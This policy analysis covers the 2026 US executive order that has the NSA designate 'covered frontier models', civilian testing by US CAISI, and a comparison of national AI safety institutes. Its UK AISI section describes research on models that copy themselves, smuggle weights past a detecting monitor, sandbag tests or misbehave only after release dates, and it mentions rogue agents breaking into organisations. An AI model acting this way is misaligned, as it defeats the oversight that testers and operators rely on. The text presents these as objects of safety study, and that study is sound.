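In 2026 the NSA's director became responsible for deciding when a model is so good at hacking that the government should have a chance to see it before almost anybody else. This job is faster and more delicate than funding research, where the agency can wait years for findings about AI systems in general. A company can't ignore an official judgement on a product it is about to sell as easily as a university can ignore a call for proposals it dislikes.

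Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigned this job and also created the clearinghouse for software flaws. A civilian body, US CAISI, was already testing models by agreement with their developers. The order sets up a second, classified process alongside those agreements but doesn't mention them.

### How a model becomes "covered"

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, usually with a score at the end. The order, as the White House published it, sets out this procedure:

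1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. They had to consult White House officials and NIST, the standards agency to which US CAISI belongs.
2. They also had to determine a threshold. A model that reaches it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. The order gives none of them a veto.
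4. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
5. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
6. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

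Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. An earlier White House draft gave the government 90 days, and an early unsigned version would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a month before public release. If a developer plans to release a model to its partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months ahead of the public.

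The wording of the third step is ambiguous. The order's preceding sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold. Read literally, the order has the NSA's director set the threshold but doesn't specify who decides whether a given model has crossed it. Defense One and most other commentators take it to mean that the director decides about individual models. The literal reading would allow another agency to apply the NSA's standard, which a developer disputing a result might prefer.

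The agencies must consult NIST in the first step, when they build the benchmark, but the order doesn't list NIST among those the director must consult in the third. The director can still choose to consult it.

The designation marks a model as something to share with defenders as well as guard. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

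The order also covers only one kind of danger, a model's ability to hack when asked. A model could give excellent advice on making a pathogen, or regularly do things its operator had forbidden, and still fall below the threshold because it is mediocre at breaking into networks. The order also doesn't measure how likely a model is to hack without being asked.

### The civilian route

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let US CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test their models before release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that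 the details soon disappeared from the government's website. The link later led to US CAISI's site, and officials did not immediately explain the deletion.

US CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and published some of them. The best-known one, from the autumn of 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, many of them public. The American models did better throughout, especially in software engineering and hacking tasks, and DeepSeek's were easier to hijack, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). The commerce secretary used the result to warn against relying on foreign AI, but anyone who suspected political bias could run the public tests on the same models and compare the scores.

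The two routes were never completely separate, because the civilian testers had a way to draw on the NSA's knowledge even before the order. US CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department announced in November 2024. It brings together experts from several departments to test models for dangers such as hacking and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The NSA was one of its first members, along with CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's national laboratories.

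As far as public documents show, the work now divides like this:

| | The NSA's route | US CAISI's route |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive Order 14409 | Agreements with individual companies |
| Dangers tested | Hacking | Hacking, and biological and chemical weapons |
| Outcome | A designation that opens the way to early access | An evaluation, with no formal label |
| Developers taking part | Not announced | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
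| Public record | The order itself | Some evaluations, and guidance on methods |

Both routes involve testing a model's hacking ability, and no public document specifies whether a company that has shown a new model to US CAISI must show it to the NSA separately. A single shared test would be cheaper for everybody, but two independent tests would be more likely to catch a mistake if the testers compared results afterwards.

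US CAISI is poorly placed to act as a counterweight. It gets US$10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

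### How voluntary is voluntary?

Ten days after signing the order, the administration issued a separate directive telling Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and a limited version of it, Fable 5, which the company had just released widely. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, although it thought the concern behind the directive did not justify the measure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the directive as an export control order and puts the shutdown at nineteen days.

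OpenAI had a milder experience two weeks later. It confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restricted period lasted two weeks.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. That slightly overstates the case, because both episodes came before the framework was finished and there is no public sign that the government has used it to block a release. But the order's ban on licensing means only that this part of the order doesn't authorise a licensing scheme. It leaves export controls and every other existing power untouched.

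A company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider those other powers, and cooperating may not protect it. Anthropic was already working with American intelligence agencies to test classified systems when the administration restricted its models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a security firm, so control over who gets it would give the government real leverage.

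The NSA has a further interest in early access because the June directive told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. The directive also tells the agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and encourages them to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one, Defense One reports.

The NSA is a customer for the models it judges. When Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said he wanted "access to all the models", he was speaking about both roles. A low threshold for designation would give the agency more models sooner, whether or not the extra ones were dangerous. But each designated model takes time to test, and a company that feels cheated can leave a voluntary scheme.

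### A framework the public hasn't seen

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists some of what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may also share a model with a foreign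 government.

Defense One did report one exclusion. In August the White House told major developers that the testing would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The article gives no reason, but one may be that 30 days' notice makes most sense when a developer releases a model in stages, first to partners and then to customers.

The exclusion still leaves a large gap. A company can withdraw a closed model, block a criminal's account or add a filter, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If an open-weight model could hack as well as a covered frontier model, the case for examining it before release would be stronger. The government can test it after release, but by then everyone else has access too.

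The exclusion also affects competition, but whom it helps depends on the terms. Developers of open-weight models avoid a possible delay, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that they were largely left out of the preview. A small developer that releases its model on the web doesn't know whether the rules will eventually apply to it, while its largest competitors have read them. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

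By early December, the NSA did not appear to have announced any covered frontier models. That could mean no model has qualified, developers have not submitted any, or the designations are secret. In August, Kosiba wouldn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

### The autumn's other judges

On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House that added another way of judging models. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum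 standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

An auditor hired under the accord could examine hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems unexpectedly, since the promised controls cover all of these. But each company hires its own auditor, and by November the government had not said how it would monitor compliance.

At the same December meeting, officials repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement included no reasoning that other cryptographers could examine, so a bank that depends on encryption has to take the assessment on trust. It may well be correct, and the NSA's codebreakers are the obvious people to make it.

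In October the president also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that such appointments shift safety decisions to national security officials, who expect discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

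Civilian testing has also become more secretive. In August, members of Congress began asking why US CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. ValueTheMarkets, a financial website, reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, ordered the halt. It cites no document for this, so the halt is better supported than the claim that he ordered it.

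The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press says it has stopped altogether. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and bypass their operators' controls. It wrote them with the NSA's security centre and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

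US CAISI's partnership with Scale AI also produced a public account of DualChem, a chemistry test whose 600 questions have both harmless and harmful uses. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about two thirds correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. US CAISI still publishes methods and helps partners publish results about models in general, but official findings about particular American models have become scarce.

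### One office sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and make the final decision on each model. It objects that nobody outside the agency with the right technical knowledge could then catch an error. The order's consultation requirement partly addresses this, since the National Cyber Director or the head of CISA could notice a strange result. But both work for the same president as the NSA's director, and the order doesn't require the NSA's director to follow their advice.

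Secrecy makes the concentration of power more serious. *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, in the National Law Review, points out that the order leaves the threshold to the classified process. Companies therefore can't learn from any public text what would make a model "covered". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She also doubts that developers' staff will learn everything about their results without security clearances. The order does say that agencies should share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean a full report or very little.

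A hypothetical case shows how much outsiders miss. Suppose the benchmark has 200 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60 per cent. Company A's model solves 124 tasks (62 per cent) and Company B's solves 116 (58 per cent), so the NSA designates only A's model. A delays its release to give the government its 30 days, while B releases its model at once and wins customers A had expected. The public sees only that A's model came out later, and perhaps hears a rumour about the reason.

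The simplest explanation is that A's model is better at hacking and the NSA applied one rule to both. But the gap could also be luck. If the results on different tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{200}+\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{200}}\approx 0.049$$

That is nearly five percentage points, more than the four-point gap between the two models, so B's model could easily have come out ahead on another 200 tasks of the same kind.

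The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves each task one time in five scores 20 per cent with one attempt per task and about 67 per cent with five, because it needs to succeed only once. So "60 per cent" means very little without the rules of the test, and a tester who gave A's model more attempts, better tools or more time could have produced the whole difference. Alternatively, an official might have raised the threshold from 55 to 60 per cent after seeing B's score.

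| Possible explanation | What outsiders would need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| The gap was luck | Both scores and the number of tasks |
| The testers treated the models differently | The rules on attempts, tools and time |
| Officials moved the threshold | The threshold and the date they set it |
| The tasks happened to resemble A's training data | The tasks themselves, or a trusted person who has seen them |

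Only the last explanation requires anyone to see the tasks. Company A may be able to check little more than the public can. Even if the NSA tells A its own score and the threshold, A can't check that B faced the same test, because B's score is confidential too.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A realistic test of hacking ability might contain working attacks on real software, which would help criminals if published. Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the particular questions and score higher without getting better in general.

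These reasons apply to the questions, but much less to other information about the tests. Scale kept DualChem's data out of models' reach but still described the test and its results. NIST openly announced a programme, started in July, that tests models on data it withholds. In December, UK AISI named two OpenAI models that had completed its hardest hacking test, without publishing a guide to the test, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

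De Mooy proposes a similar division for the American framework, one borrowed from export controls. The government has long published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that bring a product under those controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies can then work out their own obligations.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read a key length off a design, whereas hacking ability shows up only in testing. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or on capabilities. A screen based on computing power would be easy to apply, but it would catch some large models that are poor at hacking and miss some small ones that are good at it. If a capability threshold is published, a developer that knows the threshold is 60 per cent might train its model to fail a few tasks to stay below it.

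That risk is real, but a secret threshold doesn't remove it. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. A developer that asks about several versions would learn roughly where the threshold is, unless the framework limits such requests. Secrecy therefore best hides the threshold from people who have no model to submit or disguise, such as academics, journalists and customers.

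Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy differently, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does. Its columnist thinks the scheme mainly lets the government learn early about new abilities that matter for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This probably describes the NSA's motives accurately, but it supports keeping the findings secret much better than it supports hiding the rules, such as how long a review may last and how a developer can appeal.

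The argument from expertise has a similar limit. NSA staff have broken into well-defended foreign networks and have seen how foreign services do it. They are better placed than almost anyone else to judge which skills would make a model a serious threat, and some of what they know can't go into a public report. That is a strong reason for them to design and run the tests. But their director doesn't need to make the final decision, because the NSA had already shared its knowledge with a civilian-led group through the TRAINS Taskforce.

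The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. It also proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's evaluation standards from outside, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres work for government under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The Federation admits that its approach would take extra time and money but thinks both are manageable.

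Publishing the criteria seems easy to defend, since a rural hospital that wants early access would learn what it has to show and an attacker would learn almost nothing. The outside assessors are harder to defend because they take money from the defence and intelligence agencies. The Federation argues that they would have no stake in the outcome because they don't take money from AI developers, but one of the four centres it suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works mainly for the NSA. That centre could catch an arithmetical mistake but would find it awkward to report that the NSA had moved a threshold. The Government Accountability Office would be freer to report this, since it answers to Congress and has its own cleared staff.

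## How national AI safety institutes compare

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023. Several other governments have since created public bodies to study or test advanced models, usually under a civilian ministry. These bodies work on many of the same problems as signals agencies, such as models that can break into networks and agents that obey planted instructions. But only some have a published arrangement with a signals agency, and only one can fine a company.

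The comparison below uses public documents to cover nine of these bodies. "None found" means that those documents show no formal link, though officials may well talk informally or in secret.

| Body | Host | Legal powers | Budget | Main topics | What it publishes | Formal link with a signals agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | None of its own | £60m a year planned, plus £120m over an unstated period | Misuse, loss of control, persuasion, effects on society | Trend reports, papers, test software | Yes, with the NCSC |
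| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry; CIFAR runs the university research | None | C$50m over five years, C$27m of it through CIFAR | Deepfakes, misinformation, privacy, bias | Results of the projects it funds | None found |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department | None | US$10m a year | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Methods, and few recent findings on named models | Yes, with the NSA through TRAINS |
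| INESIA (France) | National-security secretariat and economy ministry | None of its own | No separate figure found | Evaluation methods, national-security risks | Research and methods from its members | With the cyber-defence agency, which doesn't intercept |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | None | A$29.9m to set it up | Model capabilities, harm to users | Guidance and research | None found |
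| Singapore AI Safety Institute | A university research centre | None | S$50m for the whole centre | Testing, safe design, AI-made content | Research and joint tests | None found |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | A government technology agency | None | No separate figure found | Evaluation, red-teaming, standards | Guides for companies | None found, though the defence ministry takes part |
| European AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information, test, restrict and fine | Part of the Commission's budget | Large-scale risks from general-purpose models | Guidelines and a code of practice | None found; the EU has no signals agency |
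| CnAISDA (China) | An association of research bodies | None | No figure found | Frontier risks, dialogue with other countries | Members' research | None found |

### Why they differ

AI safety institutes seem to work with signals agencies mainly when they test models for hacking ability. Britain and Canada each combine interception and protection in one agency, but only the British institute has a published partnership with that agency. UK AISI has to judge whether a model could carry out a realistic attack on a well-defended network, and GCHQ's staff know more about such attacks than almost any university. The Canadian institute mostly funds professors, who can study deepfakes without access to threat reports. The American body tests for hacking ability and, like the British institute, works with a signals agency.

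The EU's AI Office is also concerned with models that can hack, but unlike the national institutes, it has no signals agency of its own to work with, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

Legal powers depend more on markets. AI companies want to sell to the EU's 450 million people, so the EU can set conditions. Britain has a smaller market, and its one large developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Britain has so far relied on being useful to developers, which costs money because testing a frontier model takes highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. A body that mainly awards grants can run on a small staff.

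### What UK AISI studies

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists six areas of risk: hacking, science that could help make weapons, crime, AI systems that escape control, effects on society, and manipulation of people. The institute withholds some of its methods and aims as too sensitive, and the public version omits the details of the weapons-related science.

The institute had built more than 80 automated tests for hacking. It also asks specialists in cyber security and AI to work with a model directly, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of it. It planned to compare beginners who have an AI model with beginners who have only the internet. This comparison is relevant to the NSA's worry that AI will make many beginners good enough at hacking, which tests of the model alone can't settle.

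The work on loss of control goes well beyond anything in CSE's or LASR's public calls. One set of 50 tasks measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

The institute also studies sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, or misbehaves only where testers are unlikely to see it. It distinguishes three forms: a model might recognise the test, misbehave only when it sees evidence that the date is after any pre-release test would have taken place, or misbehave so rarely that a short test misses it.

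On remedies, the institute separates control from alignment. Control assumes that a model may be untrustworthy and tries to stop it from doing damage. The institute has sketched how a company might argue that an agent won't leak secrets:

1. A red team makes the agent try as hard as it can to steal data.
2. The company's safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in that test.
3. The company estimates the chance of a leak from the test results, with a cautious margin.

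The first step fails if the agent deliberately underperforms, because the red team then doesn't see everything it can do. The second may no longer be valid if an engineer later gives the agent access to one more database.

Alignment tries to produce a model that doesn't attempt harm at all. One approach has two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than working out a difficult answer alone. The institute is working on a known flaw in this idea, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater rests a false conclusion on two claims, each of those on two more, and so on for 30 levels. The argument then has

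$$2^{30}\approx 1.07\ \text{billion}$$

claims at the bottom. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find which of the billion claims is wrong. Research like this may take many years to help anyone, and a signals agency with networks to defend now has little reason to pay for it.

UK AISI also publishes tools and results. It says that in June 2026 it released a benchmark on whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, and opened parts of its testing software to the public. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025. The institute's red team found a way round the safety rules of every system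 it tested, but the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

Those figures are old for this field, but they still let outsiders follow how quickly models improve. An agency that works mainly in secret rarely provides that kind of evidence.

### Its money

DSIT, the science and technology ministry that then hosted the institute, gave it £66 million for 2025/26. The ministry planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to maintain "current operations", according to DSIT (2025). At 2.5 per cent inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about as much as £56 million in 2026/27.

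The government changed course in the autumn of 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute but didn't say what period the money covers. If the Treasury spreads it evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, the institute will have a total of £100 million a year.

*AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, calls UK AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models and contrasts its funding with the US$10 million a year that its American equivalent gets. The column presents £240 million from the government and an annual budget of £66 million as if they were separate, but the £240 million is the total for four years at £60 million a year.

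The AI Security Institute spends some of its money on outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work such as protecting critical systems from failure and preventing misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects under the larger Alignment Project and said new partners had brought the scheme's total funding to £27 million. The Canadian institute was a partner when the scheme began in 2025. British and Canadian civilian bodies are therefore paying for the long-term research that the signals agencies' open programmes mostly leave out.

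### Testing by permission

UK AISI sees new models before release because developers agree to show them, and in 2026 this arrangement proved fragile. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

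On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit describes this as a reversal by Washington that Narayan had lobbied for. He cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The episode shows a weakness that better relations with companies can't fix, because even if a developer is willing to share a model, its own government may forbid it.

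*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model, reports of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants Parliament to create a legal power to obtain access and a new regulator that could delay a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would be separate from UK AISI, which would supply technical evidence.

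A good argument for keeping safety institutes separate from regulators is that a company will probably show its worst results more readily to researchers than to an office that can punish it. But a regulator without its own experts would depend on the institute for every difficult judgement, so the two might be less independent in practice.

The government has already proposed a narrower change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that in October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even if Parliament passes the clause, a company could still face a British legal demand that the US government forbids it to meet. It would then have to disobey one government or stop offering the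 model in Britain.

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office now also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, which gives it a conflict of interest, because the institute's scientists might find reasons for officials not to use AI. The NSA has a similar conflict because it is a customer for the models it evaluates. But UK AISI publishes more of its work, so outsiders are more likely to notice if its findings become less critical.

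### UK AISI, the NCSC and LASR

The work of Britain's AI safety institute and LASR overlaps. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), a Telecoms.com article published when LASR began, observed that the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, "seems to cover a lot of the same ground". Both work on the security of AI systems, the institute is a partner in LASR, and they share other partners such as GCHQ's NCSC.

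Their jobs differ. Suppose a planted e-mail makes a government department's AI assistant send private files to a stranger. UK AISI would measure how often such e-mails work on various models and how well the models' safeguards work. LASR would fund researchers and companies to study the weakness or build a product that protects against it. The NCSC would advise the department on what the assistant should be allowed to access, and help the department recover after an attack.

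This division is an interpretation of what each body does, and their work overlaps. UK AISI's agenda includes poisoned data and planted instructions, which LASR also works on. The institute also has formal links with a signals agency. It works with the NCSC and LASR to identify the hacking scenarios that matter, then defines which abilities a model would need to carry them out. Its team that tests safeguards also works closely with the NCSC.

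Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's director at the end of 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to *AI Security Institute*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source. A director who knows GCHQ can get help from it quickly, but his background also gives outsiders a reason to watch whether GCHQ's priorities start to displace the institute's own.

The bodies have begun to work more closely together because AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that UK AISI, the NCSC and the culture and digital ministry will develop ways to respond to and contain such incidents. The autumn Budget then provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents, and £70 million for an NCSC centre that will look for weaknesses across the country's networks, according to Professional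 Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

Some duplication in research is useful because two teams may find different flaws, but duplication is more dangerous in an emergency. If an AI agent is spreading through hospital computers, somebody has to decide within minutes whether to disconnect them, and four bodies with related duties could each wait for another to act. The government's promised incident response plan needs to specify who makes that decision.

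### Canada: a funder more than a tester

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute sits in the innovation ministry and has no regulatory authority. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory organisation, leads the institute's research on the government's priorities. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit research organisation, has C$27 million for projects that university researchers propose.

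CIFAR (2024) said that a scientific committee would guide its part of the institute, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes, in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton. CSE has no reserved seat on the committee, and the institute's published arrangements don't appear to give it any other formal role. The National Research Council's projects include cyber security, so they are the most likely place for CSE to contribute informally.

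The two programmes nevertheless share people. Nicolas Papernot, co-director of CIFAR's programme when it began, also belongs to David Lie's group, which CSE and NSERC fund. Canada has fairly few specialists, so this overlap is almost unavoidable, and it lets ideas pass between the programmes without any agreement between the institutions.

CIFAR's programme and CSE's calls differ more in their topics than in the people involved. CIFAR's programme began with risks that already affect the public: deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy, bias and discrimination. Research Money reports that it set aside, at least at first, the risk that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that it excluded AI's environmental effects. CSE's calls concern messy data and models that can handle it.

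| | CIFAR's programme | CSE and NSERC's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who the research should protect | Mostly the public | Mostly organisations that rely on AI, including CSE |
| Bias | A main topic | Part of data quality; fairness is one aim of Lie's project |
| Privacy | Includes health records | Includes privacy during training |
| Typical grant | C$100,000 for up to a year, or up to C$700,000 over two or three years | C$1.4m a year for four years |
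| Classified work | None announced | Required of some members |

CIFAR could award 56 of its small grants with the C$5.6 million that went to Lie's group. Small grants spread the money across more ideas and people, including those who couldn't get a security clearance, while a large grant lets a group hire students for a whole degree. Neither is obviously better, but a professor who wants stable funding has a reason to prefer the programme that involves the signals agency.

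Privacy and data quality are where the two programmes come closest. One of Papernot's concerns is models that learn from text written by other models, which increasingly fills the web. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is in a rare dialect, and a new model learns only from 1,000 sentences that an older model wrote. Even if the older model reproduces the dialect at the right rate, the chance that none of the 1,000 sentences contains it is

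$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If that happens, the new model's training data contains none of the dialect, and any later model trained only on its output can't recover it. Real training sets are far larger and mix old human text with new machine text, which slows the loss. But CIFAR could still fund research on this problem to be fair to the dialect's speakers, and CSE could do so because an intelligence target might speak it.

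Papernot also suggested cryptography as a way to make developers, instead of regulators and the public, bear the cost of testing. In outline, such a test could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to one version.
2. A tester chooses the questions.
3. The developer runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that hash gave those answers.
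4. The tester checks the proof, which takes much less computing than running the model, and never sees the weights.

For the largest models, producing the proof still costs far more than running the test. The proof also doesn't show that customers later get the same model. But the idea is attractive for a country like Canada, which has no power to demand a developer's weights and little money to run them.

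### France: security without interception

France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, in January 2025. It is a partnership of existing bodies and has no separate legal identity. The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers it with a directorate of the economy ministry. Its members include the cyber-defence agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government office that analyses digital platforms.

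France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is separate from the foreign intelligence service that intercepts communications. The French AI safety institute can therefore draw on government cyber defenders without involving people who might want to exploit a flaw. But the defenders may learn less about how foreign services attack. AI testing in France is closer to the centre of the national-security system than in Canada, but less closely tied to interception than in Britain.

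### Australia, Singapore and Japan

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, two years after Britain, and put it in the industry department. The institute studies both the capabilities of models and harm to their users. Australia's strong signals agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issues guidance on AI security, but we found no formal link between it and the institute. Britain's institute, however, announced a deeper partnership with Australia's in May 2026.

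In 2024 Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The government had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million. The institute works on testing, the safe design and use of models, ways to identify AI-made content, and policy. Singapore is a small trading country that wants foreign companies to trust AI systems tested there, which helps to explain why the institute's work is closer to product assurance than to intelligence.

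Japan established its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also deals with software security. Many ministries take part, including the defence ministry, whose intelligence headquarters intercepts communications. A signals organisation could therefore contribute through the ministry, though this is a weaker link than the published partnership between UK AISI and the NCSC. The Japanese institute's early output included guides for companies that want to evaluate and red-team AI systems themselves.

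### The EU can compel

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

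The strictest duties fall on models that pose a "systemic" risk, meaning one that could spread widely through the EU. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, so the largest model in the poisoning experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues needed about

$$6\times(13\times 10^{9})\times(260\times 10^{9})\approx 2\times 10^{22}$$

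operations, some 500 times too few to count. Anyone can do this sum before training starts. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. The European figure is a crude guide to danger, because a smaller model can be a better hacker than a larger one, but a developer can at least find out in advance that the rules apply.

The AI Act excludes systems that governments use solely for national security, defence or military purposes. It would therefore not cover a signals agency's model for choosing which messages analysts read.

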